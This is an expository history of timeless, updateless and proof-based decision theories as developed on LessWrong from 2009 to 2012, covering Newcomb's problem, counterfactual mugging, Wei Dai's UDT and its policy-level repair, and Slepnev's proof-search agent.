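# The Collaborative Development of Timeless, Updateless and Proof-Based Decision Theories, 2009 to 2012

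## The puzzles, the people and the forum in 2009

Timeless, updateless and proof-based decision theory are three related accounts of rational choice that a small group of writers developed between 2009 and 2012, mostly on LessWrong, a public discussion forum. Decision theory is the study of which action an agent should take, given what it believes and wants. For forty years academic philosophers had disagreed about puzzles in which someone predicts the agent's choice before the agent makes it. The LessWrong writers thought each of the two established theories mishandled some of these puzzles. They were also thinking of an unusual kind of agent, a computer program that others can copy, simulate or read.

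Eliezer Yudkowsky devised timeless decision theory (TDT). Its central rule is that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the computation it runs, everywhere that computation is run. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), and Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev then worked on versions of it in which the agent uses logic and formal proof to reason about its own choice. All four started from the same few puzzles.

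### Newcomb's problem and the two established theories

Under both established theories, an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a probability and a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes, of probability times utility. A ticket that costs $40 and pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − $40 = $10, so an agent that cares only about average winnings buys it. The two theories differ in which probabilities go into the sum.

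Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights outcomes by their ordinary conditional probabilities given the action. The value of an action *a* is Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*), where *o* runs over the outcomes, and the agent treats its own choice as evidence like any other. In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent counts only what the action would cause. This is often written Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) U(*o*), where "do(*a*)" means setting the action by outside intervention, while everything that is not an effect of the action stays as it was.

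The two sums differ in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) uses a version in which a superintelligent Predictor offers a player two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take box B alone or take both. The Predictor put the million in box B if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the player to take both. By the time the player chooses, the Predictor has moved on and the contents of box B cannot change. The player has watched a thousand such games, and the Predictor was right in every one.

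Suppose the Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Under EDT, if the player takes only box B, the million is 99 per cent likely to be there, so the choice is worth $990,000 on average. If the player takes both boxes, the million is 1 per cent likely to be there, and the average is $11,000. The player therefore takes one box, and would do so for any accuracy above 50.05 per cent. Under CDT, the player uses the same probability *p* that box B is full for both choices, because neither can change what is in it. One box is worth $1,000,000*p* and two boxes are worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever *p* is, so the player takes both.

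One-boxers point out that everyone who took one box is a millionaire, while everyone who took two has a thousand dollars. Causal theorists reply that the Predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. They argue that if a being paid a million dollars to anyone who believed the sky was green, that belief would be profitable but still unreasonable.

### Solomon's problem

Solomon's problem is the standard case against EDT, which might look like the better theory on Newcomb's problem alone because agents who follow it get the million. The name comes from a 1978 version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper about King Solomon and another man's wife. Yudkowsky uses chewing gum in his version, partly because readers of the other popular version have to imagine that smoking does not cause cancer, and people reason badly from premises they know to be false.

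In his story, researchers find that 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10 per cent of people who do not. Then a further study shows that most gum-chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks the deaths down accordingly:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Within each row, chewing gum lowers the death rate. The gene makes people vulnerable to abscesses, and natural selection has also given its carriers a taste for the gum that partly protects them. Chewers die more often as a group because so many of them are carriers. (The manuscript's figures do not quite fit together, since no mixture of the two rows could give chewers a death rate as high as 90 per cent or non-chewers one as low as 10. If 95 per cent of chewers and 5 per cent of non-chewers carried the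 gene, the overall rates would be about 85 and 15 per cent, which is close enough for the argument.)

An agent that follows EDT in the simple form given above avoids gum, because learning that it chews would be bad news about its genes. An agent that follows CDT considers only the gum's effects, and chews. CDT looks right here. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that a careful evidential agent would also chew the gum. But Yudkowsky notes that the defence's own proponents believe the same reasoning leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it removes EDT's main practical attraction for a one-boxer.

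According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Updateless decision theory*, CDT fails because it treats the agent as an uncaused cause, outside the world it acts on, and EDT fails because it ignores the distinction between causation and correlation.

Nozick had asked one-boxers to explain what difference between the two problems could justify ignoring the dominant action in one and taking it in the other. Most two-boxers hold that there is no such difference. Yudkowsky gave a preliminary argument that there is one. If a causal agent could bind itself before the Predictor's examination, it would bind itself to take only box B, because the binding would cause the Predictor to fill the box. It would see no point in binding itself to avoid gum. So even by CDT's own standards, the two problems differ once the agent can plan ahead. Yudkowsky wanted a theory under which an agent would take only box B and chew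 the gum without having to bind itself.

### Identical programs and a coin already tossed

The Prisoner's Dilemma adds a second agent. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes two suspects who each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other, and in the one-shot version they play only once, so neither has a reputation to protect. Confessing (called "defecting") leaves a suspect better off whatever the other does, but if both reason this way, they each serve five years instead of the one year they would have served if both had stayed silent ("cooperated").

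Now suppose both players are the same deterministic computer program, running on the same input. They must make the same move, so either both cooperate or both defect. A program that follows CDT still treats its twin's move as fixed and finds that defecting is better either way, so both copies defect. EDT cooperates here but mishandles the chewing gum problem. The group wanted a rule under which a program cooperates with its twin for the right reason, and still defects against an opponent that would cooperate with anybody.

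Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), posted on 19 March, was the puzzle that did most to push the work beyond Yudkowsky's starting point. In it, a being called Omega is perfectly honest and can predict how people would act even in situations that never arise. Omega tosses a fair coin, which comes up tails, and asks a person for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the person $10,000, but only if they would have paid the $100 on tails.

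Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. The person knew nothing of the game before the toss, so they could not have signed a contract or promised to pay. Omega will never come back. Even under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which there are many parallel branches, the coin lands tails in almost all of them, so few versions of the person saw heads and could benefit. Paying therefore only loses $100. But before the toss, being willing to pay was worth $4,950 on average, and anyone who had known about the game in advance would have wanted to be someone who pays.

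CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money in this problem, because the coin is known to have come up tails and that is the better choice in that world. A person who wants to pay therefore has to reject the procedure both theories use, which is to first learn which world one is in and then choose what is best there.

Readers took both sides in the comments. One argued that a person who heard from Omega, "I would have given you $10,000, but you are the sort who refuses", would wish to be the other sort, and that being the other sort just means paying when asked. Another answered that the coin had already landed, so the two branches no longer had equal chances. A third reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly the people who would refuse Omega. If either being might turn up, it is no longer obvious that paying is the better policy, and a later commenter calculated that it is better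 only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. Others thought this was irrelevant, because in Nesov's problem Omega has already appeared and No-mega has not.

### Programs that reason about themselves

People who discuss Newcomb's problem usually leave the Predictor's method vague. If the player is a program, the Predictor can read its source code or run a copy. The player can read the same code. It might do so to find where else its computation is running, inside a Predictor or a twin, since what happens there depends on the same code, or because it is considering rewriting itself. Yudkowsky wanted a new theory because he sought a foundation for describing agents that keep stable preferences while they rewrite their own source code, according to Edge's short biography *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*.

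An agent needs a formal system to reason about code with certainty. A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules of inference that let a machine check every step of a proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can express claims about what a given program will output. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system must be consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when one adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Both properties matter for an agent that acts on what it proves, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including "this action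 is best" for every action, and an unsound system may lead the agent to act on a proof of something false.

The group's work on such agents led to the one described in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). This agent searches for proofs, in Peano arithmetic for example, of how much utility the world contains if its program makes a given choice. It doesn't need to be told where it is in the world, because if a Predictor contains a copy of its program, some proof will identify the copy and trace its effects, however the copy is embedded.

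Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, argued that a program cannot deduce its own decision in advance, even if it can prove things about programs. If there were a method for predicting one's own decisions, somebody could build an AI that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite. An agent therefore has to reason about its options before it knows what it will choose, even though its code already determines the choice.

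### The contributors

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, seeding it with his posts from an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. He was a paid research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. According to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), he had founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. By August 2011 the forum had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month, but only a handful of them worked on decision theory.

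Dai's background was in cryptography. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists two patents filed with Microsoft in the 1990s, the software library Crypto++, and b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital cash that the bitcoin white paper later cited. In 1998 he also launched everything-list, a mailing list on the idea that all possible universes exist. He worked through questions of probability and choice there for a decade before LessWrong existed. In April 2009, the month of his first LessWrong post, he was still writing to another list about making encryption code run faster.

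Nesov was on the forum within weeks of its opening. Slepnev posted as cousin_it and wrote some of the clearest explanations of UDT. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) includes one of his results, with its proof, from a draft he never published. Gary Drescher had already published a book discussing Newcomb's problem. He proposed his own theory, "metacircular decision theory", in a LessWrong comment in August 2009, and he supplied one of the hardest test cases to the workshop list, a private mailing list on decision theory.

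Nisan Stiennon, Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire joined later. Fallenstein has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Vienna, according to *Our Team* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute was later renamed. She had attended four MIRI workshops before MIRI (2014) announced her hiring. LaVictoire, who posted as orthonormal, wrote an introduction to the new theories for other forum readers in 2012 and became a full-time research fellow at MIRI in March 2015, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Both took these jobs after the theories had taken shape. In 2011 the institute had a Research Associates programme for outside contributors, but associates received no salary and not enough support to do research full time, according to a reply in *the singularity institute is expanding its research program*.

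### Precursors and chronology

Douglas Hofstadter had already argued for "superrationality" in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He held that players who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same answer, and so should cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of that idea, and cites Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) among the earlier alternatives to CDT and EDT. Dai's message of March 2006 came closer to UDT. It describes an ideal agent that identifies the mathematical structure that it is, finds the larger structures that contain it, decides which of those it cares about, deduces what each option would lead to in each of them, and takes the option whose consequences it prefers overall. Dai later called the message "a 2006 proto-UDT", a remark recorded in Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran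 wrote about Joshua Von Korff's procedure, which takes one box in Newcomb's problem and gives the causal answer in a smoking version of Solomon's problem. A commenter under Nesov's post later pointed out that Von Korff had also come up with counterfactual mugging.

The dates below come mainly from *Timeline of decision theory*, *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* and the list of later posts that link to *Counterfactual Mugging*.

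| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March 2009 | Nesov posts counterfactual mugging |
| 20 July 2009 | Yudkowsky posts a list of problems that he cannot solve with TDT |
| 13 August 2009 | Dai posts the first version of UDT (UDT1), in which the agent picks an output for the input it has received |
| 20 August 2009 | Drescher proposes metacircular decision theory in a comment |
| 5 September 2009 | Nesov extends counterfactual mugging to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that mathematics already settles |
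| 18 or 19 February 2010 | Dai posts UDT1.1, in which the agent picks a whole policy, a complete mapping from possible observations to actions |
| April 2010 | Drescher poses the problem "agent simulates predictor" on the workshop list |
| 2010 | The Singularity Institute releases Yudkowsky's manuscript on TDT |
| 14 November 2010 | Slepnev posts a new explanation of UDT |
| 19 May 2011 | Slepnev publishes Drescher's problem on LessWrong |
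| 2011 | Dai proposes a further version, UDT2, on the workshop list |
| 13 March 2012 | LaVictoire posts his introduction to the new decision theories |
| 21 March 2012 | Dai posts a problem about bargaining under logical uncertainty |
| 6 June 2012 | Dai lists the problems that had motivated UDT |
| 10 September 2012 | A further proposal, "counterfactual reprogramming decision theory", appears on LessWrong |

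## Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

Wei Dai posted his theory on 13 August 2009 because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish timeless decision theory soon. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) combines ideas from the forum's discussions with some of Dai's own. The name "updateless decision theory" came later. Dai treats a decision as the output of a computation. The agent judges each possible output by everything that would follow from it in all the worlds it cares about, including those that its observations rule out.

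### Choosing an output

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, which holds all its memories and sensory data. It has to choose an output string, Y. It cannot choose Y by running S, because the question is what S should be.

Suppose the algorithm S is comparing two outputs, Y and Z, for input X. Any program that calls S with input X will get Y in one case and Z in the other, and someone who knows that program's code can work out how the rest of its run would differ. Dai calls these differences the computational consequences of the choice. Logical consequences are a wider class. A program may contain no copy of S but have a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same output, so if S returns Y then S′ must return Y too. S′ could also be less closely related to S, returning only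 the first bit of S's output or agreeing with S on only some inputs. A predictor's forecast can therefore depend on the agent's choice even if the predictor never runs the agent's code.

Dai brings in the physical world by treating the universe as a very large program that contains S. A preference about the world then becomes a preference about how that program runs. If the agent is unsure which program is the universe, it keeps a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. An execution history E*i* is a complete record of one way P*i* might run, and a utility function U assigns a number to each combination of histories E = ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. If what the agent wants in one world does not depend on what happens in the others, U can be simplified to a weight for each program and a separate utility function for events inside it. The weights then act as prior probabilities.

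The last component is what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition". For each possible output Y, it supplies a probability distribution P_Y over the combinations of histories, which states how likely each one would be if S returned Y on input X. The agent returns the output Y* that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) U(E),

where the sum runs over all combinations E. One reader could not see how the choice of output affected this sum, since both factors are functions of E alone. The output comes in through the subscript, because the intuition supplies a different distribution for each Y. The sum has the same form as in CDT and EDT, but here the probabilities reflect what would follow, logically as well as physically, from S returning Y.

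In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs S twice, once inside the Predictor and once when the player chooses. If S returns "one box", both calls return it and the player gets $1,000,000. If S returns "two boxes", both calls return that and the player gets $1,000. The agent takes one box without having to bind itself in advance. In the chewing gum problem, the gene does not depend on what S returns, so its probability is the same for both outputs and chewing is better whether or not the gene is present. (This assumes that the gene acts through the agent's tastes, which reach S as part of X, and leaves S itself unchanged.)

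Yudkowsky congratulated Dai in the comments and described the move to logical consequences as the key insight behind his own theory. But he said he still did not know how to handle Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging, the puzzle in which Omega asks for $100 after a coin toss.

### Counterfactual mugging as a program

In Dai's version, the agent pays on heads, the reverse of Nesov's original. The world program takes the result of the coin toss as its argument and starts the AI's balance at $100. On heads, it calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S answers "give $100". On tails, it runs Omega_Predict, which works out how S would have answered "heads", and adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". The AI gives each run a weight of one half and values every dollar equally. With a reliable predictor, the balances are as follows:

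| S's answer to "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The AI pays. Dai required only that answering "give $100" make the favourable prediction sufficiently more likely, not that Omega be infallible. With his figures, paying costs $100 in half the cases, or $50 on average, and each percentage point added to the chance of the $10,000 is worth $50 on average. Paying is therefore better if it raises that chance by more than one percentage point, as it would with a predictor that is right 51 per cent of the time whether or not the AI would pay.

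An agent that updates would give the tails run a probability of zero and refuse. A UDT agent uses its input only to find out which parts of the world programs its answer will affect. It can ignore any program that never calls S with that input and does not depend logically on S's answer, because such a program adds the same amount to every option. The tails run stays in the calculation because Omega_Predict depends on what S would say on heads. Dai credited this no-update solution to Nesov. People continued to disagree about whether an agent that has seen the coin land should reason this way.

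### Learning without updating

Dai's second example shows that an agent that never updates can still learn. Balls are drawn one at a time, without replacement, from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears, so a confident correct prediction scores close to zero, the maximum, and a confident wrong one scores far below zero.

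The world program takes a number *n* that fixes the order of the balls. Ten balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and the AI's goal is the highest average score over all of them. Before each draw, the program calls S with the history of colours so far.

Suppose the first ball is red. S's answer to the history "red" matters only in the runs that begin with a red ball, because the program never calls S with that history in the others. Of the runs that begin with red, four-ninths continue with red and five-ninths with white. S should therefore return the *p* that maximises 4/9 log *p* + 5/9 log(1 − *p*), which is 4/9. A Bayesian who had updated on the first draw would give the same answer. The argument works for every history, and the best prediction is always the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. Dai printed one sample run:

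| Draw | Red balls left | Prediction of red | Ball drawn | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 10 | 0.500 | red | −1.00 |
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 0.444 | red | −2.17 |
| 3 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | white | −2.85 |
| 4 | 3 of 7 | 0.429 | white | −3.66 |
| 5 | 3 of 6 | 0.500 | red | −4.66 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.400 | red | −5.98 |
| 7 | 1 of 4 | 0.250 | red | −7.98 |
| 8 to 10 | none | 0.000 | white | −7.98 |

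Together, these predictions give each of the 252 equally likely colour sequences a probability of 1/252, so the final score is log₂(1/252) = −7.98 whatever the order. An AI that answered 0.5 every time would score −10.

The agent acts as if it had updated whenever its answer to an observation matters only in worlds where it really receives that observation. This condition fails in counterfactual mugging, because the agent's answer to "heads" also matters when the coin lands tails. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that Bayesian updating might be just an approximation, valid only when the agent's actions meet certain independence conditions.

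### Copies, observers and an absent-minded driver

Dai came to the theory through anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer, rather than through puzzles about predictors. He recalled in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that this was his original reason for thinking in an "updateless" direction. *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai 2012) includes Sleeping Beauty as well as Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Sleeping Beauty, a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, with no memory of any earlier waking, and has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. In the comments, Dai traced the first item on his list to a post he wrote in 1997, when he had no interest in AI and was wondering how people would use probabilities once it became possible to copy minds. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*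 records a message of his from September that year titled "copying related probability question".

The list also includes indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. In June 2009, two months before he posted his theory, Dai argued that such uncertainty does not fit standard expected utility theory. That theory rests on the axiom of independence, under which someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A. The axiom is plausible when A and C are outcomes in different possible worlds, since only one of those worlds is real. But if *p* is the probability of being one copy of a person rather than another, both copies are real, and what happens to one may change what the other should want.

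He illustrated the problem with a game. Someone copies a person in their sleep, and the original and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Only one of the vaccines may work, and the aim is for at least one of the two to receive a working vaccine. Both should press C. But "I receive vaccine A" has no fixed utility, because its value depends on what the other person receives. If the person considers what happens to both, each button has the same consequences whoever presses it, and the probability of being the original no longer matters. The problem is simple under UDT. The world program calls S twice with the same input, and the output "press C" gives each vaccine to one person.

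In September 2009 Dai applied the theory to the Presumptuous Philosopher, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, physicists have narrowed their search to two theories of the universe, T1 and T2, which look equally likely, and under T2 there are a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher tells them they need not run the experiment that would decide between the theories, arguing that one's own existence makes T2 about a trillion times more likely. The argument applies the self-indication assumption, the principle that one's own existence favours theories with more observers.

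Dai turned the story into a decision. The experiment costs one dollar, and skipping it will kill someone if T1 is true. A UDT agent does not update on its own existence, so each theory keeps a weight of one half. But S runs about a trillion times as often in the T2 worlds, so skipping the experiment saves a trillion dollars there for every person it kills under T1. An agent that adds up everyone's gains and losses will skip the experiment unless it values a life at more than a trillion dollars. An agent that cares about the average observer in each world will run the experiment. Dai concluded that UDT converts anthropic problems into ethical ones. He admitted that he had wavered over whether to adjust his ethics to fit his views about probability or the other way round.

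Yudkowsky found the consequences startling. In his example, if a coin lands tails, one person wakes in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake in green rooms. Under UDT, someone who wakes in a red room would act as if the chance of tails were still 50 per cent, even though waking there seems to be strong evidence for tails, since almost every copy sees green on heads. Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite", but he thought an agent that expected to face counterfactual muggings might be forced to accept the theory.

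A month after the first post, Dai discussed the absent-minded driver problem, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had introduced in 1997. A driver comes to two intersections, X and then Y, which look the same to him, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. He gets 0 if he exits at X, 4 if he exits at Y and 1 if he continues past both. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, his expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3.

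When he reaches an intersection, however, he may reason differently. A driver who follows that plan always reaches X and reaches Y two times in three, so he might assign probability 3/5 to being at X. If he holds that figure fixed, his expected payoff becomes 3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/3. He now wants to abandon the plan he knew was best, although he has learned nothing he did not expect to learn.

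Piccione and Rubinstein regarded this as a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road differ, but are not inconsistent. Their rule for the driver on the road still uses the probability of being at X, which Dai's solution does not need. His world program calls S at each intersection with a random string as the input, and the average payoff is highest if S answers "exit" to one third of the possible strings, which is the same as the original plan. Dai was not fully satisfied, because the theory gives the right choice but leaves unclear what the driver should believe about where he is.

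One commenter on the 2012 list thought that such puzzles were not real problems. An engineer can treat the command to two robot arms as a single variable, whether the arms share one controller or each has its own identical controller. UDT works the same way for identical copies with the same input. The commenter added that the approach still works when the copies can tell themselves apart, which was the case in which Dai had found a fault in his own theory.

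### The flaw in UDT1 and the move to policies

In the urn and driver examples, Dai had S choose a complete rule, which mapped histories to predictions in the first and random strings to exits in the second. In his published formula, however, S chooses only one output, for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that an agent that chose each output well would follow the best rule overall, but in February 2010 he reported a counterexample.

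Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and has to choose A or B without talking to the other. They get $10 each if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

Copy 1 needs to know what would follow if S returned A on input 1, which depends on what S returns on input 2. Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, so both options appear to be worth nothing, although the copies could easily win. Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, so both options appear to be worth $10. Copy 1 is indifferent and might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

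Dai named the repaired theory UDT1.1 and the original UDT1. An agent under UDT1.1 first sets its input aside. It works out what would happen under each policy it could follow (there are four in the copying game) and picks the best. It then looks up what that policy prescribes for the input it received.

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
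| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie, but both copies run the same search and break the tie the same way, so they choose the same policy. If they choose the third, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), wrote out both versions formally. McAllister represents the mathematical intuition as a function M. In UDT1, M takes an input X, an output Y and a combination of histories E, and gives the probability that the programs would run in that way if the agent returned Y on receiving X. The value of an output is

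EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E),

and the agent returns the Y with the highest value. In UDT1.1, M takes a whole input-output mapping *f* in place of the single input and output:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) U(E).

The agent finds the mapping *f*\* with the highest value and returns *f*\*(X). The input X does not appear in the second sum, so the agent can calculate *f*\* once and reuse it for every later input.

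The change removes the difficulty in the copying game because *f* already specifies both S(1) and S(2). For the third policy in the table, M gives probability 1 to the history in which copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. Under UDT1, M has to predict S(2) from S(1) alone. The UDT1 formula allows an M that also wins, by linking A to victory on input 1 and B to victory on input 2, but its designer would need to have found the winning policy already.

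Better tie-breaking would not be enough either. Suppose the copies get $20 each when copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, and $10 each for the reverse. One policy is now clearly the best, and a UDT1.1 agent finds it, but a UDT1 agent still cannot infer S(2) from S(1) = A.

A full search over policies is enormous. An agent with two options and only ten bits of input has 1,024 possible inputs and 2^1024 policies. McAllister has the agent search only the mappings it may, for all it knows, be implementing. The LessWrong Wiki interprets this as allowing for an agent that does not fully control its own algorithm and has to gather evidence about the parts already fixed.

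Dai's repair works when all the agents have the same source code and preferences. He found the example discouraging for the harder case in which they differ. He had hoped that agents with different goals could reach a good and fair outcome if each considered how its choice was logically correlated with the others' choices, but in the example this reasoning had failed even for two copies of one agent that wanted the same thing.

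### The two problems Dai left open

In August 2009 Dai told Yudkowsky that his proposal had "huge gaps". The first was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what it believes, so the output of a known program always has a probability of 0 or 1. An agent under UDT cannot be such a reasoner. It has to estimate what Omega_Predict will return before working it out, and consider what would follow from outputs that S will never return. It also does not know what it would do in all the other worlds on its list, which it needs to know to compare its options. The 2012 list gives another example, an agent that has to make reasonable decisions involving the unsolved computer science question of whether P = NP.

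Dai simply assumed that the agent had a mathematical intuition that could supply the probabilities. He was not sure that maximising expected utility was the right response to this kind of uncertainty, and called it a temporary placeholder. McAllister's version also does not specify how M arrives at its probabilities, which must add up to 1 for each option, or how much of the world programs' code M can read.

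One commenter proposed avoiding the problem by having the world program contain clearly marked calls to an "oracle" that returns the agent's future output. The agent would substitute each of its options at the marked places, simulate the result and pick the best, which leads it to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Without the marks, the agent would have to recognise which parts of the world depend on its output, and Rice's theorem implies that no general method can do this for every program. The reply under the post was that an AI has to use methods that sometimes give wrong answers, so it needs a way to handle mathematical uncertainty anyway. Someone who writes a world program with the right marks may also have already solved most of the decision problem. An AI that met Omega in real life would have no such program to work from.

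The second gap was how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. People care about things like health, friendship and fairness, while U takes execution histories as input. Someone would have to specify which patterns in a record of computation count as a person who is well. Dai argued that if the translation were faithful, the AI's decisions would serve the preferences of the people who built it. A commenter compared an AI without such a translation to a powerful engineering program given a random building plan. The commenter doubted that programmers could simply type in the right plan, because people can act on their preferences but cannot state them in full.

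Both problems are hardest in Dai's third example, which uses the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. An AI in such a multiverse would need preferences over all of mathematics, and it would try to "optimize" whatever parts of mathematics depended on its decisions. Dai wanted this multiverse to be the default setting for a general decision theory because nobody can rule the hypothesis out. Thinking about the hypothesis had led him to UDT, because he could not see what consequences except logical ones a decision might have if all mathematical structures exist. When a reader asked why he did not first solve the problem for small, finite worlds, he answered that he wanted people to see how much work was left.

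## Ambient control and choosing by proof search

In 2010 Slepnev and Nesov replaced Dai's unspecified "mathematical intuition" with formal proof, for the simple case where the agent is certain about its world. The agent and the world are both deterministic programs, and the agent has the source code of both. Slepnev published the algorithm that August in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), building on Nesov's idea of ambient control. Nesov explained the idea a month later in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010).

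### A world program with no parameters

Slepnev's set-up has two functions. The first, `agent()`, returns a whole number that stands for an action. The second, `world()`, calls `agent()` and returns the resulting utility. In his model of Newcomb's problem, 1 means taking only box B and 2 means taking both boxes. In standard Python, it comes to this:

```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
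    if agent() == 2:
        return box_a + box_b
    return box_b
```

The first call to `agent()` is the Predictor's forecast, and the second is the player's choice.

A control problem usually has an adjustable setting, such as a dial, and a rule for how the outcome depends on it. Nesov pointed out that `world()` has no such setting. It takes no input, and replacing each call to `agent()` with the agent's code, which also takes no input, leaves a single program that always returns the same number. Nesov called this a constant program, and the agent's task is to make its output as high as possible.

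In Nesov's first version of the program, the player's choice and the contents of box B are both determined by calls to `agent()`. In the second version, the Predictor runs a different function, `agent2()`, to decide what goes into box B. Like Dai's subroutine S′, `agent2()` always gives the agent's output but may have quite different code. An agent that searched this version for calls to itself would find only the player's choice, so it would treat the contents of box B as fixed and take both boxes, as under CDT. Readers of both posts suggested substituting each possible action for the calls to `agent()`, much as a commenter had proposed to Dai, but this works only for the first version.

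Nesov's third version passes the agent's action to the world program as a labelled input, while the Predictor still runs `agent2()`. This doesn't change the problem, but a solver who sees the label may be tempted to consider only what the action does through that input. Nesov's solution is to put the action back into the program, ignore where the pieces were joined, and have the agent work out every dependence from scratch. In a comment under Slepnev's post, he extended this to a world program that contains two functions, `agent1()` and `agent2()`, and an agent that knows its own code in a third form, `agent3()`. If the agent can prove that all three give the same output, it can decide exactly as before, even though its own code appears nowhere in the world program.

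Nesov called this control "ambient" because the agent does not act from any one location, and part of its task is to find out where its decision makes a difference. His wiki entry *Ambient Decision Theory* describes the theory as a variant of UDT that replaces the mathematical intuition with first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". The theory deals with how an agent can influence something that already has a fixed definition. Whether the agent should update on its observations is a separate question.

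Nesov argued that an agent can control the output of a constant program even though that output is already determined. The agent can infer some facts about `world()`, but usually not its final value. It also cannot infer statements about its own decision, such as "agent() = 1", but it can make that statement true by returning 1. Doing so also settles everything that follows from the statement, including the value of `world()`.

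### The proof-search agent

Slepnev's agent chooses in three steps:

1. It goes through every proof up to a fixed length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, and collects the theorems of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U".
2. It finds the theorem with the largest U.
3. It returns the A in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, both of the theorems it needs have short proofs. Assume that agent() = 1. Then the test for 2 fails in both places, so box B holds $1,000,000 and the program returns that amount. Now assume that agent() = 2. Then box B is empty, and the program returns 1,000 + 0. The agent has therefore proved:

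- agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000
- agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000

It returns 1 and takes one box. Neither proof depends on how `agent()` works, because each uses only the code of `world()`.

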